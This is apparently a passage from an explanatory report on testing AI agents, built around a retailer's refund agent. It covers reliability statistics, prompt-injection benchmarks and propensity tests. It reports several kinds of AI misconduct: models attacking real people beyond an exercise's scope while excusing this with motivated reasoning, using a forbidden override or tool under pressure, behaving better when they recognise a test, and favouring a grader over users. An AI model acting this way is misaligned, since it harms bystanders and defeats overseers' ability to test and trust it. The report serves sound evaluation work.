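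Software can check some rules without such a judge. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 tasks built from a payments company's workflows and checks whether they obey the rules throughout each task. In one example, an account holding $60 must always keep at least $20. If the agent pays out $60 and a later refund restores the balance, the final balance is acceptable, but the agent has broken the rule. Qwen3.8-27B reached its goal in 42.0% of runs but did so without breaking a rule in only 32.7%, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes were invalid. GPT-6 Sol reached its goal without breaking a rule in 61.3% of runs, and did so in all three runs of a task for 40.0% of tasks.

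An employee who looked only at the closing balance would miss a violation like the one in the example. The retailer should have its payment software enforce such a rule at every step, and the testers should confirm that it does.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose much less than accuracy across 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

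These two ranges are not directly comparable. An agent that nearly always fails can still score well for consistency, so even the worst agent has a high reliability score. The experiment also covers only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give some reasons why they might be wrong. Very high accuracy could make the other measures unimportant. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. Also, if reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

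Newer models still score lower when they must succeed repeatedly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%.

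The questions needed no tools and only one reply, so they tested models rather than agents. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, which makes failure more likely than in ordinary work. But some of the errors matter for a refund agent that examines photographs of broken items, because about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Extra reasoning helped little with this. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its repeated success fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. A retailer that lowers the reasoning setting to save money should repeat its tests at that setting. It could also have an employee look at the photographs in expensive claims.

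The same results complicate the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose from 96.8% to 97.8%, while success on all sixteen tries rose from 83.4% to 92.4%. Part of the larger gain is arithmetic, since removing a few errors makes an unbroken run of successes much more likely. The Princeton measures are designed so that reliability does not rise automatically with accuracy, which helps researchers find out what kind of failure remains. A retailer mostly wants fewer failures of any kind, so the rate of repeated success is more useful to it.

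Deployers can accept a less reliable agent if a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant, because a person can discard its mistakes, but that the same agent would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

### Hostile instructions hidden in data

The Princeton experiment doesn't include deliberate attacks such as indirect prompt injection, in which a customer hides instructions for the agent in a complaint or photograph.

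To test whether an agent follows malicious instructions, testers plant some in the material it reads. They check whether the agent takes the forbidden action and whether it still completes the customer's genuine request. They should also include harmless messages that look suspicious, such as a customer asking about a refund to a new card, because an agent that refuses all of these would be secure but not very useful.

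Resistance varies widely between models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, an AI judge found that hidden instructions compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. Newer and more capable models weren't always safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so this figure isn't evidence of resistance. Testers should count a run as successful resistance only after confirming that the agent had the chance to read the planted text and act on it.

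OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that GPT-5.6 resisted injected instructions better than earlier OpenAI models in every evaluation. Some of the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose early versions OpenAI had also used in developing its models. The evaluations included attacks and settings held back from training, but a deployer would still want results from independent testers.

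Public competitions provide some of that evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring contest that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and several major AI developers. Participants look for hidden instructions that make leading models leak private data, destroy files or make unintended payments. The contest is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks because participants can change their approach after each failure.

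A low success rate per attack can still leave a large risk. *AgentCanary* (2026) warns that even moderate rates add up as agents handle more interactions. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success and can then reuse what worked, so one effective message could produce hundreds of false refunds in a day. An error budget based on accidental mistakes would not account for this deliberate repetition.

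The retailer should therefore choose its controls on the assumption that some attack will eventually succeed. Its payment software can block transfers to any card except the one that paid for the order, and can cap the total for each order whatever the agent requests. Testers can then run the attacks again and measure how much money gets out.

If the agent keeps a memory between conversations, an attack may not take effect immediately. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers, just by sending an agent messages, planted false memories that could influence its later actions. Testers should therefore follow each attack with several ordinary complaints from other customers and check those refunds too.

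## Testing how the agent tends to behave

An agent that handles refunds accurately and consistently may still break a rule that keeps it from finishing a task. Suppose the retailer's agent must check with the courier before it refunds a damaged parcel, and the courier's system goes down for an afternoon. The agent can wait, pass the complaint to an employee, or break the rule and pay without checking. If it pays and then writes in the log that the courier confirmed the damage, it also deceives whoever reads the log. If it pays by using a managers-only override, it also exceeds its authority.

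Capability and reliability tests can miss this behaviour because they rarely include cases where the rules and the goal conflict. The courier's system works in most test cases, so the agent can both finish the task and obey the rule. Such conflicts will sometimes arise in real use, and training may have taught the agent to favour the goal. Developers train agents partly by rewarding finished tasks, and a shortcut that the scoring software doesn't detect earns the same reward as honest work.

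### Giving the agent a real choice

In a propensity test, testers create such a conflict on purpose and record what the agent does. The agent must be able to take the unacceptable route, because otherwise testers can't tell restraint from inability. It must also know the rule, or a violation may be a misunderstanding. Finally, it must have an acceptable option, even if that is only to stop and tell someone.

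For the refund agent, testers could connect the managers' override to a simulated payment system, state in the agent's instructions that only managers may use the override, and take the courier's system offline. A tester playing the customer then threatens to post a bad review unless the money arrives today. The agent passes if it waits or hands the case to an employee. The testers should also run the same complaint with a polite customer and the courier's system working. If the agent still uses the override, the pressure isn't the cause.

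Testers should calculate the rate of misconduct using only the runs in which the agent faces the choice. Suppose they run the scenario 200 times, and the agent gets as far as the payment in 150 runs. If it uses the override in 6 of those, its rate of misconduct is 4%, not 3%. The other 50 runs are not evidence of restraint, because the agent may have failed to find the order.

### PropensityBench

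*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, November 2025) contains 5,874 tests of this kind. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself or gathers resources without permission. The tests come from 979 scenarios, each run once under each of six kinds of pressure.

In each scenario, the agent can finish its task with either of two tools. One is safe. The rules forbid the other, and the agent's instructions state the harm it would cause. Both are proxy tools, which return realistic messages but have no effect outside the simulation. A model can therefore choose a dangerous action that it lacks the skill to carry out itself, so the result reflects its choice, not its ability.

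The safe tool always fails. Its error message blames the software behind the tool, so that the agent doesn't waste time correcting its own request. The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, the first from automated systems and the last from senior executives. Depending on the test, the messages concern a deadline, financial losses, scarce computing resources, a threat to replace the agent, an offer of more power, or the weakness of the oversight. The agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and 12 more after each one, which makes 156 in all. Its score for each field is:

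propensity score = scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool / all scenarios

Sehwag and colleagues then average the four fields. Under full pressure, the models they tested scored 46.9% on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. Most models did much better before the pressure began. OpenAI's o3 then used the forbidden tool in only about 2.2% of scenarios, but the small model Qwen 3 8B did so in 57.8%. More capable models did not reliably behave better.

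When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left its description and the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A retailer should therefore test its agent with the real tool names, because an agent that avoids a tool called "unauthorised override" may still use one called "quick refund".

The 46.9% counts failures at any of the 13 stages, so it is not the chance that a model breaks a rule in an ordinary task. The agent could never finish the job safely, and if it stopped trying, the next message arrived anyway. Even a 5% chance of breaking a rule at each stage would add up to about 49% over the whole test, if the stages were independent. Sehwag and colleagues also recorded the stage at which each model first broke a rule, which is probably more useful to a deployer. Many failures came as soon as the pressure began, which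 is worrying because an impatient message is normal in customer service.

These results describe models that were current in 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Tests of newer models in 2026 used different scenarios, so they can't show whether the average has fallen. In those tests, some models still broke rules often, while others hardly ever did.

### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

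A lower score is always better on PropensityBench, which makes sense when the test concerns chemical weapons. But an agent can have too little of a useful tendency or too much. The refund agent will pay fraudsters if it trusts customers too readily, and it will refuse refunds to people whose goods are broken if it trusts them too little.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a mathematical model for such cases, in which an agent is likely to succeed when its propensity lies within an ideal band. In their example, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless agent takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first. On a scale of risk aversion, the ideal band for this choice runs from −3 to 1. The chance of success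 is:

chance of success = *A* × *S*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *S*(*a*(*u* − *θ*)), where *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *θ* is the agent's propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first *S* becomes small when the propensity is too low, and the second when it is too high. The slope *a* sets how sharply the chance of success falls at the limits, and *A* scales the curve to peak at 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the slope steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at each limit.

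With a basic slope of 1, an agent in the middle of the band, at −1, always makes the right choice. An agent at the upper limit of 1 makes it about 54% of the time, falling to 17% at 2 and 4% at 3. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for a capability, where a higher level never makes the right choice less likely.

To find an agent's propensity, testers give it many choices with different bands and calculate which value of *θ* best fits its successes and failures. The width of a band depends on how much the agent loses by following the tendency. If an agent that likes red must pick the pot with more money, even a slight bias makes it choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but only a much stronger bias makes it choose the red pot when the blue one holds $200. The retailer could vary its test claims in the same way, from barely suspicious to plainly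 false, to find out how trusting its agent is.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on six families of models, using prompts to push each model's tendencies in both directions. Their estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. However, the researchers induced these tendencies deliberately, and a faint tendency that nobody intended may be harder to measure.

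In October, some of the same researchers released a much larger set of materials. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism, conformity and the need for power. GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-5.1 then judged the ideal band for each item without access to the intended one. Its band matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of items, and was within one level of it at both ends for 83.2%.

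An error of one level matters here because each item is meant to distinguish one level from the next. The comparison also checks only the items, not any AI system. For now, a deployer can use the battery for ideas about what to test, but not to justify a pass mark.

### Whether questionnaires reveal what agents do

The battery consists of questions about what to do in a described situation, but an agent may not act the way it answers. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a language model's answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves. The model and the agent differ in the information they receive, the actions they can take, how they interact with their surroundings, and their internal processing.

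One example concerns a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads that a new version will take over tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same position would find the news in an email, surrounded by lunch plans, office chatter and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out for itself that it could make a copy, and it would have many other options. A questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour correctly and report it honestly.

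PropensityBench supports their case. Sehwag and colleagues found that models called the forbidden tools unsafe more than 99% of the time on average when asked about them, but often used them under pressure.

The best reply is that answers can be useful without matching actions exactly. Psychologists accept questionnaires about human character when people's answers correlate with their behaviour, and researchers could look for the same correlation in agents. If models that give worse answers also tend to act worse, researchers could use a quick questionnaire to pick out the ones that need closer testing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence hasn't yet settled the question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' successful predictions are some evidence for questionnaires, but they didn't involve agents doing long tasks with tools.

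The retailer can therefore treat a bad answer, such as one in which the model would use the managers' override to please a customer, as an early warning that costs almost nothing to get. A good answer is much weaker evidence and isn't a reason to remove an approval step.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that unusual data was leaving its research systems. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.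 AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In some exercises, AISI had mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, so the goal conflicted with the rules. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution in 7 of its 10 runs with such instructions.

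To find out why, AISI replayed the incident with changed information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold replaces it with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up the results of the model's actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

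With about four added facts on the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 added facts, it went on to attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition might have worked better in the user's instructions, where such limits normally appear, but a 12% failure rate is another reason to prefer a hard limit wherever one is possible.

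Anthropic had found something similar in September when it assessed four other incidents in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, which also involved Mythos 5, Anthropic replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Testers should vary both the evidence of harm and the evidence about permission, because a model may respond to only one of them.

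Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. In AISI's replays, six of seven models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models.

These replays also bear on the dispute about questionnaires. All seven models correctly answered that an attack would do harm, so that question couldn't distinguish Opus 5.5 from the six that attacked. Asking whether the maintainer was real was more revealing, because Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model for believing the maintainer was simulated. But the investigators asked in the middle of a long task, when the agent could see a summary of its work, and a short hypothetical question might not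 have brought out those arguments.

### Reasoning that excuses the action

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool and inferred that an AI was running the project. Many human programmers use such tools, so the file was no evidence either way. Every invalid argument the investigators found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, in which case the attack would have been acceptable.

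They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing tasks. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the details of that training. Anthropic searched its own training records and could not find a single cause, but it found another sign of bias in its earlier Mythos 5 incident. When it showed the tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the copy doing the task had been.

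Many attacks came with no excuse, because the model's reasoning never mentioned harm. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

This is a problem for anyone who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it did something. In July, Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had called the internet a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If the refund agent writes that a customer is "probably a test account", its monitor should check the account.

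### Results for eight models

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models on them. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the agent could then attack someone outside the exercise. The table gives the share of runs in which a model attempted the final step of such an attack, and the main reason stated in its reasoning for not attempting it in the other runs.

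| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
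| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% do not deserve equal trust. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more skilled version of GPT-5.5 with the same tendencies might attack more often, so a deployer that upgrades its model shouldn't rely on the old result.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's imitation of its earlier incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but 1% or less in AISI's exercises. A propensity rate therefore describes how a model behaves in a particular kind of situation. The retailer needs tests built from its own rules and the situations that could lead its agent to break them, because it can't predict how often the agent will misbehave by multiplying one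 of these rates by its number of refunds.

AISI and Anthropic agree that newer Claude models misbehaved less in these tests, but they don't agree on why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Anthropic's explanation has some support, because models showed less biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate when it added more training aimed at good conduct. But AISI's data can't show which explanation is right, because the models that behaved better were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct.

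### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It can make a bad agent look good. Suppose an agent would break a certain rule in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see:

observed rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × real rate = 0.2 × 10% = 2%

The testers don't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, so they can't work backwards from the 2%. If they observe no violations, the agent may be well behaved, or it may recognise nearly every test.

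An agent may also suspect that its environment is simulated but not that anyone is judging its behavior. This can raise the measured rate of misbehavior, because the agent may treat its victims as fictional and do things it would not do to real people. In AISI's 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

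Even so, evaluation awareness weakens good results more than bad ones. An agent that behaves well in a test may stop doing so once it no longer suspects it is being tested. A violation shows that the agent will break the rule in at least some circumstances. A deployer can't easily dismiss the violation by arguing that the agent thought nothing was real. Mythos 5 gave that same justification while attacking a real person, and some models state during ordinary use that they are in a simulation. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation.

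Testers can look for signs in an agent's reasoning that it suspects a test, and report the results separately for runs with and without them. This will miss some cases. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in just 2% of runs, but when investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it described a test of its conduct 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the model may also have noticed more than it wrote down.

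More realistic tests help. For the refund agent, testers can copy the layout, spelling mistakes and irrelevant details of real complaints, and place one tempting case among fifty routine ones. They should avoid scenarios in which every detail points to a moral dilemma, because real complaints are rarely like that.

### Siding with the grader

An agent could also learn to behave well only where it expects to be scored. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training agents, a grader scores the model's attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The developer wants the model to learn to do what users need, but it might learn to satisfy the grader instead. Both lead to the same behaviour only while the grader rewards what users need.

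In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run (Højmark et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

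The result shows that more reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency, but not that the released o3 behaves this way, because the training run had left out safety training. The danger for a deployer is that an agent may do well on a test because it has worked out what the test rewards. The retailer can try a version of the experiment without any retraining. It could tell the agent that an automatic checker looks only at how quickly cases close, while the written policy requires a careful check of each claim, and see which the agent follows. This would be weaker evidence than Højmark and colleagues', because an agent might reasonably take a remark about the checker as an instruction.

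### Assessing models before their release

Tests designed in advance can miss the situations in which an agent misbehaves. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not lead it to expect misconduct as serious as that in its four incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one but expects other gaps remain.

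In October 2026, METR proposed that assessors of an unreleased model first survey the record of its misbehaviour during the developer's internal use. They then test whether this record understates the risk, for example because nobody noticed the worst cases or because the model had few chances to do harm.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows why the second step is necessary. Its first scan covered about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. The scan had missed some records of runs with internet access, and a fourth incident was discovered in August while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. But a search of any size can find only what the models have had the opportunity to do, and a reviewer who accepts a model's excuses may overlook an incident in the records. Replays like AISI's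 can provide the missing evidence by changing the circumstances and checking whether a model that stopped once would usually stop. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped an attack when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most replays.

To do this work, outsiders need more than ordinary customer access. They need the records of internal use, including the model's full reasoning, and the model itself to run new tests. They also need to question the staff who know which records are missing. In its agreement with METR on the four incidents, Anthropic granted wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. AISI is also giving METR the records of its own incident for an independent review.

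A retailer will rarely get such access to the company that makes its model, but it can ask whether anyone independent has had that access and what they found. It can also record its own agent's misconduct during trials and turn each case into a set of tests that vary the customer, the amount and the excuse to see how far the behaviour extends.

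## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Suppose the refund agent handles 375 complaints in a test and gets every one right. It may have been lucky, because an agent that fails on one complaint in 500 would still have a 47% chance of a perfect result. A test can only rule out failure rates above some limit, which depends mainly on the number of cases.

### The limit after a clean test

If an agent fails each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, its chance of completing *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

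(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3. An agent with a failure rate above the limit would finish the test without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. Here, 95% confidence means that testers who always use this formula will set the limit too low in at most 5% of tests.

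*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) held out 375 cases in a clinical-audit study. If an agent handles that many cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.8%. With 3,000 cases and no failures, the limit drops to about 0.1%. With only ten, the rate could still be as high as about 26%, which is why *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises rules that give an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals.

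The numbers of clean cases in this table come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The last column uses the refund agent's cost of $0.40 per case.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if two fail | Cost if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 628 | $120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 6,300 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 63,000 | $12,000 |
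| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 630,000 | $120,000 |

The retailer's error budget allows one severe error in 300,000 actions if nobody catches errors. If each test case counts as one action, the retailer would need to run about 900,000 cases without a severe error, which would cost $360,000. If employees catch 90% of severe errors, it would need only about 90,000 cases.

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend modest tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Of eight published test suites, seven have enough cases to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none could rule out 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes more cases than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% between an old model and a new one, testers need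 about 3,700 prompts for each model.

### When some cases fail

If two of the 375 complaints go wrong, the observed failure rate is 0.53%, but the true rate could be much higher. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, finds the limit by asking how high the true rate could be before a result this good became unlikely. Testers raise *p* until the chance of seeing two failures or fewer drops to 5%. For *k* failures in *n* cases, they solve:

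sum from *i* = 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases fail. For two failures in 375 cases, the limit is about 1.7%, roughly twice the limit for no failures.

A common shortcut is to assume that the observed failure rate follows a bell curve around the true rate. With two failures in 375 tests, this gives an upper limit of about 1.2%, which is too low. With no failures, the limit is zero, which would mean the agent could never fail. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) rejects the shortcut for rates near zero, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

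Testers should also decide in advance when to stop. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends starting small and adding cases only while success still looks possible. This saves money, but the ordinary formula assumes the number of cases was fixed in advance. If testers check after every batch and stop as soon as the agent passes, a bad agent gets several chances to pass. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a wider limit that remains valid no matter when the testers stop. If developers fix the two faults, the testers need fresh complaints, because the developers have changed the agent to pass the old ones.

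### Why ten runs of 100 tasks are not 1,000 cases

Suppose 2% of complaints involve gift cards and the agent gets all of them wrong. A random set of 100 complaints has a 13% chance of including none about gift cards, in which case running the agent on the set ten times wouldn't reveal the problem. With 1,000 separate complaints, the testers would almost certainly find it. Repeated runs show how consistently the agent handles the same tasks, but they don't add new ones.

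Chatrath and colleagues therefore keep all runs of a case together when they calculate a limit. They also group cases that share a customer, patient, account or site. If one customer sends five complaints about the same furniture order, an agent that misreads the order in one case will probably misread it in the others.

A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a grouped test is worth:

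effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the average group size and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs of each task and a *ρ* of 0.5, 1,000 runs count as about 182 independent cases. A clean test would then support a limit of about 1.6%, not 0.3%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the grouping. A clean test also cannot be used to estimate *ρ*, because every result is the same. A safe alternative is to count each task once, as a failure if any of its runs fails. 100 clean tasks would then support a limit of about 3%.

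The failure rate per answer can be hard to work out from published results. Anthropic sampled five Claude 2 answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful answers to four of the prompts. Between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been harmful, so the rate per answer could be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

Failures that occur in groups can also make a system seem to be improving. Pan and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

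### Whether the test cases resemble future use

The formulas also assume that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases. Suppose 5% of next month's complaints come through a new online marketplace with a different order format, and the agent gets them all wrong. Its failure rate that month will be at least 5%, even if it passed every test.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries to see how far tests differ from real use. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most real queries are harmless, so this difference doesn't show that the test prompts are poor imitations of real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

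If only the mix of users changes, the testers can reweight their results, provided they have enough cases for each kind of user. A change of tools is harder to allow for. If a courier starts reporting deliveries in a new format, old results may no longer apply to cases that depend on those reports, so the testers have to run those cases again.

Attackers choose what to send and can reuse any message that works, so a failure rate measured on randomly chosen complaints does not give an upper bound on losses to fraud.

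### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what someone with no earlier evidence should conclude after *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure. In their model, the chance that the system runs for another *t* hours without failing is:

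*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, about 114,000 years. Someone who already had strong reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons, not the test.

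Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer to find. In one set of test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing would reveal.

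In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a parallel argument about self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, if they were, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars caused no more injuries than human drivers.

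Agents are easier to test than cars because thousands of copies can work at once. Testing may therefore be limited less by time than by money and the supply of realistic cases. The retailer has 300 past complaints, and 900,000 variations on them would not be 900,000 independent cases. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* puts the requirement at about three billion runs without a failure, which would cost the retailer $1.2 billion.

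### Getting more from fewer tests

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating on conditions that make failure likely, such as corrupted memory or broken tools. The value of finding nothing depends on how well the search distinguishes dangerous agents from acceptable ones. Suppose a search would find a serious failure in 90% of dangerous agents and 10% of acceptable ones. It would then find nothing in 10% of dangerous agents and 90% of acceptable ones, so by Kaur's method, finding nothing divides the odds that the agent is dangerous by nine (90% / 10%). If the search would instead find a serious failure in 85% of acceptable agents, finding nothing would divide the odds by only 1.5 (15% / 10%).

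This reasoning requires testers to know how often their search succeeds. They can estimate that by planting a fault in a copy of the agent and checking whether a separate team finds it. The estimate will be too high if the real agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Each complete search counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred messages during it. Testers also can't tell from a search how often the agent fails in ordinary use unless they know how common the risky conditions are.

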